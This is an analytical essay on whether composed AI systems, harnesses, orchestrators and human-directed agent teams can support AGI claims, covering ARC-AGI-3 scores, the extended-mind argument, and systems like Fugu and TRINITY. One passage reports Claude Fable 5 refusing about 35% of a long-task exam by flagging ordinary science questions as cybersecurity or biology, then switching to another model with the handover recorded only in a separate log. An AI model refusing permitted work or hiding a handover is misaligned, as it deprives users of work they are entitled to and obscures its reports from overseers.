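| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The lowest score with the adapter is 34 points above the highest score without it, and the adapter was cheaper at every setting. Where both harnesses solved a game at the same setting, the adapter runs were also about 3.7 times faster. Small differences within a column mean little, because ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run and not to average several. (The same policy caps a run at $10,000. Every run in the table cost more, so the foundation evidently made an exception.)

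In the bottom row, the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7% even though reasoning was switched off, which should have left little private reasoning to preserve. Most of the gain presumably came from compaction or some other difference in how the adapter keeps the history. The table does not isolate the cause, because the adapter changes several things at once.

OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Many people compared that figure with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The technology site TNW did too, and later corrected itself in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times Sol's score, and a different harness added another 37 points.

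TNW reports that OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, so customers of those products are buying the assembled system. It also reports that any developer can use the adapter's features through OpenAI's interface. TNW is therefore only partly right to conclude that an assembled system scored 99.9% while the product on sale is a model.

### Claude Opus 5 at 30% and at 99.95%

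In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, the Strands team, which makes open-source software for building agents, reports an even larger jump. Its harness saves the current grid in one file and adds it to a log of the game in another. Claude Opus 5 searches the log, writes and runs scripts, and puts its planned moves in a third file, and the harness carries them out. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts across 25 games and scored 99.95%, which the team contrasts with 30.16% for the same model without the harness.

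The two figures almost certainly come from different games. The public set has 25 games, and outsiders can't freely run the semi-private ones. The 30.16% is a verified score from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the foundation's policy is to take verified scores from the semi-private set. The foundation also tested Opus 5 only at high reasoning effort because it had little time, and Strands does not give the effort for its own run.

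Nobody can confidently correct for the change of games, because the foundation has contradicted itself about which are harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as much harder than the public ones, while ARC Prize states in its policy that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. Sol's scores of 13.3% and 7.8% with the official harness fit the description in *ARC-AGI-3*, but Sol is only one model. A gap of 70 points is probably too large to come from the choice of games alone, but the comparison doesn't measure how much the harness added.

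A high score on the public games is weak evidence. To show this, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on all of them by replaying recorded human moves. The Strands harness doesn't replay recorded moves, but it also isn't quite the everyday product that the team's title suggests. It builds on PRO-LONG, a harness that the foundation describes as an early partner in probing ARC-AGI-3 for weaknesses.

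NVIDIA is more careful about a similar result, a 100% score on the public games by its agent system, AVO, with Opus 5. AVO has a persistent memory and a supervisor that redirects the main agent when it gets stuck. NVIDIA warns that the rise from about 30% to 100% does not directly measure AVO's contribution, because the reasoning setting and most of the set-up also differed. The same warning applies to the figures from Strands.

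### A common interface or the system as people use it

ARC Prize gives models from different companies the same instructions and the same minimal interface so that it can compare them. Each model receives everything it needs to solve the game and has to decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under these conditions.

The foundation also worries that a score can reflect the intelligence of the harness's designers. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build general harnesses, let them see only three games, and then tested the harnesses on the rest of the public set. With Claude Opus 4.6, one of these harnesses, from Duke University, scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another. The foundation concludes that success with such a harness on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones, and The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M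 to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the first game as a known one. But neither game is among the three that the paper lists. The Duke harness therefore worked on one unfamiliar game and failed on another, which is a stronger reason to distrust a score from a single game than to exclude harnesses altogether.

OpenAI argues that its models learn in training to keep their private reasoning throughout a conversation and to continue from summaries. A test that prevents both evaluates the models under conditions they were never built for. The uniform interface also isn't fully neutral, because it most disadvantages the models that rely on the features it removes.

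The foundation's own standard seems to support OpenAI's position here. Its policy is meant to put all test-takers, human or AI, through the same procedure, and the human testers could remember their earlier thoughts from one move to the next. A complete transcript of past reasoning may contain more than a person remembers of a game, but keeping it is closer to the testers' situation than deleting it.

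But if testers accept whatever a company supplies, the company can tune its software to the benchmark. According to The Decoder, Chollet would exclude harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are available to every customer, if testers report the settings and the cost. He acknowledges "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings. OpenAI's two settings are legitimate under this rule, but the Strands harness is doubtful because of its PRO-LONG layer.

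ARC Prize decided to publish both kinds of score, with labels, because one compares models under identical minimal conditions and the other measures how well a model does with its own company's memory features. This seems the right decision, since neither score for Astra corrects the other. The foundation was less careful in its summary list of results, which shows a single ARC-AGI-3 score for each model without naming the harness. GPT-6 is listed at 99.95%, so that entry cannot be the Standard result, but readers can't tell from the list which harness Gemini 4 Carbon used to reach 99.09% in November or Claude Fable 5.2 used to reach 97.72%.

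A rule that excluded harnesses would also produce different results in different years. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, chain of thought began as an outside technique wrapped around GPT-3. OpenAI then developed it internally and sold the result as a model, o1. The rule would have excluded chain of thought in 2022 and admitted it two years later, although the model and the technique worked together in much the same way. The foundation expects the best ideas in today's harnesses to be built into models too.

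Whole teams of agents could make the same move, since the foundation cannot see what runs behind a company's interface. In Arcgentica, an early harness from the company Symbolica AI, an orchestrator assigns the work to subagents, which report back in short summaries. The orchestrator never plays the game itself. The system solved all three of the games then available.

### Code that the model writes during the test

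ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run programs in an isolated sandbox. The foundation treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. The human baseline shows what people can do in their heads, so it isn't a like-for-like comparison for a model that can run code.

A program that Astra writes can do things that Astra does unreliably by itself, such as trying thousands of routes through a simulated maze without losing track. This is a reason to deny Astra code in a test, even though a language model is already a computer program. If Astra can use code, a matching human baseline would have to come from people with laptops, some of whom could write such a program too.

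This objection concerns a comparison and doesn't invalidate the joint result. If a company sells a model with a sandbox and claims that the pair is AGI, the claim is about their joint performance. The foundation usually leaves tools off and declares any exception. It never turns on web search, which could leak the semi-private games.

The distinction is less clear than the foundation suggests, because the notes in the Standard harness are a kind of scratch pad, which the human testers didn't have. However, Astra lost the continuous train of thought that the testers had.

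### Otto's notebook

Philosophers have argued about the same boundary in people. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers compare two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries and where he writes whatever he needs to know. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind.

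Clark and Chalmers's parity principle generalises this. If something outside the head does a job that we would readily call thinking if it happened inside the head, it is part of the thinking. To count, a useful object must also meet conditions like those Otto's notebook meets. He always has it with him, consults it easily and trusts what he finds there. The information is also there because he accepted it at some earlier time, though they are less sure that this condition is necessary.

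Notes that a model writes for itself largely meet these conditions. The Standard harness returns Astra's notes on every turn, Astra relies on them, and it wrote them because it had reached those conclusions. Retained reasoning meets the conditions even more clearly. Deleting Sol's reasoning after each move is a little like taking Otto's notebook away at every street corner.

The stored reasoning is part of Astra when it runs in the adapter, but the Standard harness has no such store, so 99.9% isn't necessarily Astra's real score. The parity principle can determine which parts belong to a given system, but the claimant still has to specify which system the claim is about.

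Web search mostly fails Clark and Chalmers's test, and they expected the internet to fail it for most people. A model that searches finds pages it has never read, from sources it may have no reason to trust, and has to judge them. We would say that a person who did this had researched the answer, not remembered it. The principle therefore supports Hendrycks and colleagues' position on search, although it is more favorable to notes than they are. A fixed collection of documents that the model consults on every question and never doubts is an intermediate case. It is always available, like the notebook, but the model never accepted its contents beforehand.

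Whether a second model counts as part of the system depends on how it is connected. For example, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long pieces of work. It flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and switched partway through to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. The switch was recorded only in a separate log. The evaluators reported results for the tasks Fable 5 did alone and for those Opus 4.8 contributed to.

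If part of a person's brain took over whenever the subject was biology, everyone would still count it as part of that person's mind. By the same reasoning, the two Claude models are one system when the claim is about the product, because the handover is automatic and the customer receives the second model's work as the product's answer. Clark and Chalmers also allow that someone's beliefs could lie partly in a close partner or collaborator. But a model that occasionally asks another for advice and then checks the reply is more like a person with a colleague.

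A claim about Fable 5 alone can rest only on the tasks it did by itself. Those tasks are a biased sample, because they are the ones left after it handed off about a third of the exam. A good score on them would not show how it would have done on the rest.

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reject this way of thinking, arguing that connecting an object to a thinker doesn't make the object part of the thinking, however useful the connection is. They may be right about minds, but their objection matters less to a claim about a composed system, because the claimant can openly include the notebook in the candidate without first proving that it thinks. The objection matters more to a claim that the *model* is AGI when the results cited depended on its notes.

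### People who direct the agents

By the same reasoning, a person who constantly steers a team of agents might be part of the system, which would then no longer be wholly artificial.

Two projects from 2026 show why this matters. Both rewrote the proof of an already proven theorem in a formal language, so that a program called a proof checker could verify every step. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for any whole number $n$ greater than 2). Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* reports that dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher.

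In October, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, Axiom reports that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, produced the computer-checked version in 24 days. The work also exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

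The checker establishes that the proofs are correct, but not how much the agents would have managed alone. "Directing" a team could mean choosing the theorem and waiting. It could also mean dividing the proof into parts, noticing that an agent has gone wrong, or supplying an idea that every agent had missed. Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement of the theorem means what mathematicians mean by it, because the checker only tests whether the proof fits the statement it receives.

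A claim about the agents alone can cover everything they did after receiving the task, including any planning and division of labour by an orchestrating agent, but not decisions that people made during the run. Using the published proofs doesn't undermine such a claim, since the agents had them before they started and human experts doing the same job would use them too. The agents can be credited with the formal versions and the errors they found, but not with discovering the proofs.

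The amount of work each side did is a poor guide to whether the agents proved a theorem alone. The agents must have done nearly all the labour on the Fermat proof, since one researcher could hardly have written much of it in 11 days. But suppose a proof needs 1,000 intermediate results, and the agents complete 990 unaided while a person supplies the idea for the other ten. If the theorem depends on those ten results, the agents alone did not prove it. The claimant could say that the agents can prove most results of this kind, and that the agents and the person together proved the theorem.

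A log of people's messages to the agents would help show what the people contributed, especially if it separated permissions and technical repairs from mathematical ideas. A more direct check would be to run the project again with every human message replaced by "continue". If the agents still finished, they hadn't needed the direction; otherwise, the point where they stopped would show what the person had been contributing.

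Defenders of the agents can fairly say that human teams have managers too, and that we don't doubt a mathematician's intelligence because a supervisor chose the problem or asked for weekly reports. A reasonable standard is therefore how much direction competent mathematicians would need for the same job. If the agents needed no more than that, there would be a good case for crediting them with the result, though OpenAI's phrase "highly autonomous" may require more independence.

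The proof checker also needs to be on the list of parts. If the agents could run it as they worked, they could have found each failed step and retried it until it passed. A claim about agents with a checker may count this benefit, but it provides little evidence of how the same agents would do in a job such as managing a hospital ward, where there is no such program and a mistake may not show for weeks.

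## Whether the combination does more than its best component

A list of a composed system's parts doesn't show what combining them achieved. If a team of models scores higher than its best member, the software may have sent each task to a model that was good at it. The team may also have used more computation, which a single model could have used too. Any gain beyond these two effects comes from the models solving problems together that none would have solved alone.

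All of these gains count if only the behaviour of the whole system is being judged. Their source matters more to a forecast such as patchwork AGI, in which agents that are not general become general as a group. A system that only selects among its members cannot solve a task that they all fail, so adding a router does not close a gap that all the models share.

### Three models that each solve 60% of tasks

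Suppose that three models each solve 60% of a set of tasks. A perfect selector, which always recognises a right answer if any model gives one, fails only where all three fail. If the models' successes are independent, so that one model's result is no guide to another's, the selector succeeds on

$$1 - 0.4^3 = 93.6\%$$

of the tasks. A majority vote needs at least two right answers. On questions with only two possible answers, it succeeds on

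$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 64.8\%.$$

If the models all succeed on the same tasks, there is never a better answer to pick, and both methods stay at 60%.

Real models fall in between, mainly because some tasks are harder than others for every model. Suppose each model solves 90% of the easy half of the tasks and 30% of the hard half, which still averages 60%. Even if the models are independent within each half, the perfect selector drops to 82.8%. The vote drops to 59.4%, slightly worse than one model alone, because on a hard task two wrong models usually outvote the one that is right.

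Language models have further reasons to fail together. Developers train them on much of the same public text, and sometimes on one another's output, so they pick up the same errors and gaps. Copies of one model give different answers only because of chance or different inputs. Models can also miss the same question because the test's answer key is wrong, in which case every model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

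The overlap between models' failures can be large. In *TRINITY*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe a system that coordinates seven models. They also calculated what a perfect selector would score with the seven models' separate answers. TRINITY came close to that score on three of four benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, where it scored 61%. Working alone, the three strongest models scored 39%, 47% and 60%. If their failures were independent, a perfect selector would score about 87% with these three models alone, so they must have failed on many of the same problems.

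A system that only selects among its members cannot score above the ceiling, but a system whose members work together could. It would then have solved problems that no member had solved alone, though the members might have solved some of them with more attempts. TRINITY scored below the ceiling on all four benchmarks.

### How Fugu delegates, checks and combines

The Japanese company Sakana AI released Fugu, a composed system sold as one model, in June 2026. A customer sends a request to a single address and receives a single answer. Fugu handles the request by calling other companies' models from a pool that includes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* launch announcement claims "frontier-level performance" but not AGI.

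Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) explains how the system's two versions work. The faster one, Fugu, is a language model that acts as a router and doesn't write the answer itself. A small added layer uses the model's internal state to score each worker in the pool, and the software passes the request to the chosen worker. In a long task, Fugu chooses again at every turn. On some programming tasks, it had GPT-5.5 build the program and switched to Opus for debugging.

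Fugu-Ultra is an orchestrator that writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step has an instruction in ordinary language, the number of the worker that will carry it out, and a list of the earlier steps whose results that worker may see. The workers otherwise cannot see one another's work on the current request. Sakana AI isolates them because the others would otherwise follow the first worker's approach and add little.

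Fugu-Ultra can include a checking step in the plan. One test involved setting up a server for Python packages. GPT-5.5 built the server and concluded from a check that it was reachable. Fugu-Ultra then had Opus list everything that might be wrong, and Opus discovered that the check had reached a leftover server, not the new one. GPT-5.5 used these findings to finish the job.

Fugu-Ultra can also have one worker combine the answers of others. For a question about the computer game *Heroes of Might and Magic III*, it had Gemini and GPT-5.5 work separately, and they made different mistakes. A second copy of Gemini received both attempts and assembled a correct answer from the parts that were right. A selector could not have done this because neither attempt was correct. But Sakana AI picked this example to illustrate a strategy, and Gemini might also have succeeded by reviewing its own first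 attempt.

### How TRINITY and the Conductor learned to coordinate

Fugu is based on two research systems from 2025. One of them, TRINITY, has a coordinator that is a language model with only 0.6 billion weights, and its developers trained fewer than 20,000 numbers. At each turn, the coordinator picks one of the seven models and gives it one of three roles. A thinker plans, a worker carries out the next part of the solution, and a verifier either accepts the answer or asks for changes. The process ends when a verifier accepts the answer or the system reaches its turn limit, normally five.

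The training method imitates evolution. The software makes about 32 slightly altered versions of the coordinator, tries each on problems, and counts the correct final answers. It then averages the best versions, giving more weight to the most successful, and makes new variations of the result. This suits the coordinator because each of its numbers has only a tiny effect on whether the final answer is right. When Xu and colleagues tried a standard form of reinforcement learning instead, the system scored 25% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 61% using the evolutionary method.

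The other forerunner did use reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights on 960 problems to write plans of the kind Fugu-Ultra later used. A plan earned a reward of 0 if the software could not read it, 0.5 if it was readable but led to a wrong answer, and 1 if it led to a right answer.

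Nielsen and colleagues also trained a smaller orchestrator, with 3 billion weights. It learned to use the same workers in the same proportions as the larger one but scored lower on LiveCodeBench, which they attribute to the larger model's better instructions. If they are right, an orchestrator can do more than choose models. However, the two versions could have matched workers to individual problems differently, which could also explain the lower score.

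Sakana AI first trained Fugu by running every worker several times on each practice question and teaching the router to favour the workers that did best. It then trained Fugu on whole programming jobs, using TRINITY's evolutionary method. It trained Fugu-Ultra with the Conductor's method and rewards.

### Fugu's scores and where the baselines came from

The technical report compares both versions with three models from the pool. All scores are percentages, and the last column shows who ran the pool models:

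| Test | Fugu-Ultra | Fugu | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Who ran the pool models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software) | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 | 54.2 | 58.6 | Their makers |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 82.1 | 80.2 | 74.6 | 70.3 | 78.2 | Their makers, or from the test's leaderboard |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 93.2 | 92.9 | 87.8 | 88.5 | 85.3 | Vals AI, a testing company |
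| LiveCodeBench Pro (harder programming) | 90.8 | 87.8 | 84.8 | 82.9 | 88.4 | Sakana AI |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 41.4 | Their makers or Artificial Analysis, a testing company |
| CharXiv Reasoning (reading charts) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 84.2 | 83.3 | 84.1 | Their makers, but Sakana AI for Opus |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 95.5 | 95.5 | 92.0 | 94.3 | 93.6 | Their makers |
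| SciCode (scientific programming) | 58.7 | 60.1 | 53.5 | 58.9 | 56.1 | Artificial Analysis |
| τ³ Banking (customer service) | 20.6 | 21.7 | 20.6 | 8.4 | 20.6 | From the test's leaderboard |
| Long Context Reasoning (long documents) | 73.3 | 74.7 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 74.3 | Artificial Analysis |
| MRCRv2 (finding details in long texts) | 93.6 | 86.6 | 87.9 | 84.9 | 94.8 | Their makers |

Fugu-Ultra beat the best of the three models on seven tests, tied on one and lost on three. Its average is 74.4%, compared with 70.5% for GPT-5.5, the best single model on average. Choosing the best of the three models for each test, with hindsight, would give an average of 72.8%, which accounts for about 60% of Fugu-Ultra's lead over GPT-5.5. The rest of the lead could come from choosing well among the models within each test, from extra computation or from the models working together.

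Even those 1.5 points are uncertain, because different people ran the models under different conditions. In April, Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* post for beta testers reported 93.2% on LiveCodeBench for Fugu-Ultra and 92.4% for the best pool model. In June, Fugu-Ultra's score was the same, but the best pool model's was only 88.5%, so the lead grew from 0.8 to 4.7 points. Gemini 3.1 was in both comparisons and fell from 90.3% to 88.5%, so the testing conditions or the questions had probably changed.

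The mismatch may put Fugu at a disadvantage on SWE-Bench Pro. Sakana AI ran its own systems with a minimal harness but took Opus 4.8's score from Anthropic. According to the April post, Anthropic used a custom harness for an earlier Opus model. If it also used one for Opus 4.8, part of the router's ten-point deficit may come from the harness rather than bad routing.

The comparison doesn't control for computation either, since Fugu-Ultra can call several workers for a task that each pool model does alone. In a separate test, Sakana AI had each system run 123 experiments to improve the training of a small language model. Fugu-Ultra's average error over three runs was 0.9774, and the best single model's was 0.9781. That difference is well under half the standard deviation of Fugu-Ultra's runs.

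Sakana AI's *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* reports that the larger version, upgraded in August, gained up to 7.9 points over the June version after newer models joined the pool. It also reports that the new version beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at complex coding and reasoning without having Fable in the pool. Being able to swap in better models is an advantage of a composed system, but these gains don't show that the combination adds more than before, because the components improved. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* page on GitHub adds that the company retrains its coordinators when it updates the pool, so the gains have at least two possible causes. Running the old coordinator with the new models would help separate them.

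### One model that answers six times

A fairer comparison is between the team and a single model given the same amount of computation. The single model could, for example, answer several times and merge its answers.

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) presented evidence that mixing models works better than using one. In its method, several models answer the same request, and a model called the aggregator writes a final answer based on theirs. A mixture of only open models beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers to everyday requests.

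Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, kept the same aggregator and still gave it six answers, but took all six from the strongest model, WizardLM. This version won 65.7% of its comparisons, while the mixture of six models won 59.1% and WizardLM's single answers won 53.1%. Most of the apparent benefit of mixing could thus be obtained by sampling one model repeatedly, and including the weaker models lowered the result. Another round of merging raised the original mixture to 65.1%, but took more computation.

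Li and colleagues also tested three small models, each good at one of general knowledge, code and mathematics, because mixing should work better with specialists. In each subject, six answers from the relevant specialist beat all 13 mixtures, scoring 0.1 to 3.8 points higher than the best mixture. On a combined test in which each model was best at one part, two mixtures scored higher, by 0.17 and 0.35 points. The models were old and very unequal, which favours repeating the best one. Models with similar overall ability but different strengths, like those in Fugu's pool, might benefit more from mixing.

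### Gains and losses by type of task

Kim and colleagues found that the type of task made an enormous difference. Their teams worked with an orchestrator, by discussion, with both, or with no contact between members until software joined their answers. The changes below are relative to the single agent's score:

| Type of task | Single agent | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
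| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | −70% | −39% |

Across all the tasks and types of team, the average change was −0.3%. Financial analysis is easy to divide because agents can study the news, company filings and operations separately, and doing so under an orchestrator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. In *Minecraft*, a single agent can make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so it spent much of its effort on messages.

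The comparison may not have held computation equal. The paper says that teams and single agents used the same number of tokens (fragments of text, often a word or less) for reasoning. But teams with an orchestrator had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens, even though they succeeded about as often as single agents overall (46.3% of the time compared with 46.6%). That implies they used about three times as many tokens. The extra computation may explain part of the gain in finance, and it makes the losses in planning look worse.

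These teams were made up of copies of one model, so they test division of labour, not the mixing of different strengths. In a small trial of 13 mixed teams on web research, those with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams that worked by discussion gained 2 points, which Kim and colleagues attribute largely to the stronger member.

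They also propose a rule of thumb that teams help only if a single agent succeeds on less than about 45% of the tasks. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They compared one agent with a team of three copies of the same model, one to talk to the customer, one to use the database and one to advise on company policy. Both ran the same tasks, and the team's total output was limited based on what the single agent had used.

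In the main analysis, which covered four models from two families, the team scored 28 points lower on average. It lost by 13 and 22 points in the two cases where the rule predicted a gain. Without the limit, it at best tied while using 5.5 times as many tokens. Some of the shortfall was specific to this team. Its planning agent never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and only about a quarter of that agent's instructions to change a record were carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not rerun the full experiment with it.

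Two studies from 2026 mostly favour single models. Tran and Kiela found that one agent was best or tied at every thinking budget except the smallest. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that automatically designed teams mostly did worse than five answers from one model and cost up to ten times as much. The exception was a set of very hard mathematics questions.

TRINITY provides the best evidence that a combination can do more than its best component. Xu and colleagues gave single models five times the usual output allowance, or five rounds to correct themselves, and TRINITY still beat them on all four benchmarks. On a set of competition mathematics problems, its error rate was 12%, compared with about 13.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the larger allowance.

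But these tests allowed the models very little reasoning. On a 2025 mathematics contest with similar restrictions, the Conductor scored 66.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.7%. When Nielsen and colleagues let all the models reason at length, the Conductor scored 93.3% and GPT-5 scored 90.8%. The lead shrank from 20 points to 2.5, partly because there was little room left to improve. In the restricted test, the team of models was probably supplying reasoning that GPT-5 could do alone when allowed to.

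### Dividing the credit among the parts

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system and measures how the result changes. TRINITY averaged 70.4% over its four benchmarks, 67.0% without the three roles, and 66.0% with the roles but only GPT-5. Choosing among models therefore added about 4.5 points. Much of that gain came from matching models to subjects, because using the best single model for each benchmark, again with the roles, would have averaged 69.1%. On one set of reasoning questions, Gemini alone scored higher than the full system, 43.0% to 40.7%.

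Ablation can mislead when one model can replace another. Suppose a team of models has to write financial reports that each require searching and calculating. Model A can search, and models B and C can both calculate. Removing only B or only C changes nothing, because the other takes over. Removing one model at a time would therefore make both B and C look unnecessary, although the team needs at least one of them for every report.

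Coalitional skill games, a game theory tool that the AI researcher Kalesha Bullard works with, can represent this case. In these games, each agent has certain skills and each task requires certain skills. A group can do a task if its members have all the required skills between them. The group's value is the number of tasks it can do, or their total worth if some tasks matter more than others. In the example, A with either B or C is worth 90, while B with C, or any one model alone, is worth nothing.

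A standard way to divide the credit is the Shapley value. Imagine assembling the team one member at a time, in every possible order. Each member's credit is the average amount by which the group's value rises when that member joins:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

- $\phi_i$ is the credit of member $i$.
- $N$ is the whole team, and $n$ is its size.
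- $S$ is a group that could already be in place when $i$ joins, and $|S|$ is its size.
- $v(S)$ is the value of that group.
- The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

Model A gets credit for 60 reports, and B and C for 15 each. These shares add up to the team's 90 and reflect A's importance and the fact that B and C can replace each other.

The simple game assumes that a group can always use its members' skills and that an extra member never does harm, but the *Minecraft* results show that an extra member can do harm. For a real system, testers would have to replace the assumed values with measured scores for every group. TRINITY's seven models can form 127 groups, and developers would ideally retrain the coordinator for each one. Testers could estimate the credit from a sample of groups, but even that would require far more testing than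 a few ablations. An orchestrator can also count as a member, in which case its credit would include whatever its instructions and division of labour add.

### Which abilities a team gains

The best-supported gain from combining models is breadth. On Humanity's Last Exam, Fugu-Ultra sent most of the mathematics questions to GPT-5.5 and most of the chemistry and biology questions to Gemini. Combining strengths that the individual models already had helps a system meet any definition of AGI that requires competence at most tasks.

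Teams can also collect information from several sources at once, as the financial tasks show, and they can catch some mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that single agents overlooked information in 16 to 25% of cases after they had already established it, compared with 8% for teams with an orchestrator. The rate of contradictions was 12 to 19% for single agents and 9% for these teams. However, teams that combined an orchestrator with direct discussion made more numerical errors than single agents did, so more contact did not always help. A single model might achieve some of the same improvement if it spent as long checking its own work.

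None of these studies shows a team acquiring a basic ability that all its members lack, and they mostly did not test for one. Fugu-Ultra did worse than GPT-5.5 on both tests of long texts, although it could have passed every question to GPT-5.5. Its benchmarks don't test whether a system can retain new experiences for days or weeks, an ability on which GPT-5 scored zero under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. If a composed system gained that ability, the most likely source would be a new component built for memory, and under the simple skill game it would count as that component's skill.

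## Whether results from different configurations can be added up

Suppose a composed system passes a memory test in June. In August, its builder replaces two of the models, and the new version passes a reasoning test. The builder can truthfully say that the system has passed both tests, but no single version has passed both unless the August version also passes the memory test.

Most definitions of AGI require one system to do everything. Legg and Hutter's formula adds up the rewards of one agent, and both Metaculus questions require a single system. But OpenAI's charter uses the plural "highly autonomous systems", so one system could do the legal work and another the accounting.

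Combining results from several systems is reasonable when the question is what AI in general can do. An economist studying which jobs AI could take over doesn't care whether the same program could do all of them. A claim that a particular system is AGI is different, because a single piece of work often requires several abilities. A fraud investigator has to read contracts, check accounts and question witnesses, and each step depends on what the others turned up. If three versions of a system each have only one of these skills, none of them can do the investigation.

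### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the arrival of AGI "might be about this model" and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

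Brockman was vaguer in an interview just before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said OpenAI would "cross most people's AGI threshold" somewhere between the previous model, Astra and the next one. He also said that people have their own definitions of AGI, and that there had been no single moment when everyone agreed it had arrived.

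On 6 September, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived." OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and 400,000 more were on the way, according to Revell (2026) in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived* (2026) says he had made such a declaration before and both times sounded like someone trying to sell more chips. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", Forrester reports.

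Huang's interest in selling chips doesn't make him wrong, but he doesn't say in his post which system is AGI. In the interview, Brockman talks about a series of models, any of which might be AGI. Either claim could be true in the economist's sense, that AI in general can now do most things, even if no single version of Astra is AGI.

### The AGI Society's review

The AGI Society, which has an AGI conference and journal, responded on 10 September with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026). Neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, test or threshold, so the society compared Astra's results with tests proposed by researchers, from Alan Turing's Imitation Game to ARC-AGI-3. It considered three kinds of evidence.

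Some results came directly from Astra. OpenAI reported 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use; and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. The society reported the ARC-AGI-3 scores with both harnesses.

For other tests, the only evidence came from earlier models. The entry is "Prior GPT evidence" for both the Imitation Game (the Turing test) and the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to originate something that its designers cannot explain by how they built it.

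The society says that nobody had directly tested Astra on some other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. For example, its survey includes the Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, but OpenAI's launch results include no test with a robot. OpenAI's own definition of AGI is about economically valuable work, yet EconoTimes (2026), in an article on Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores, notes that OpenAI also reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks.

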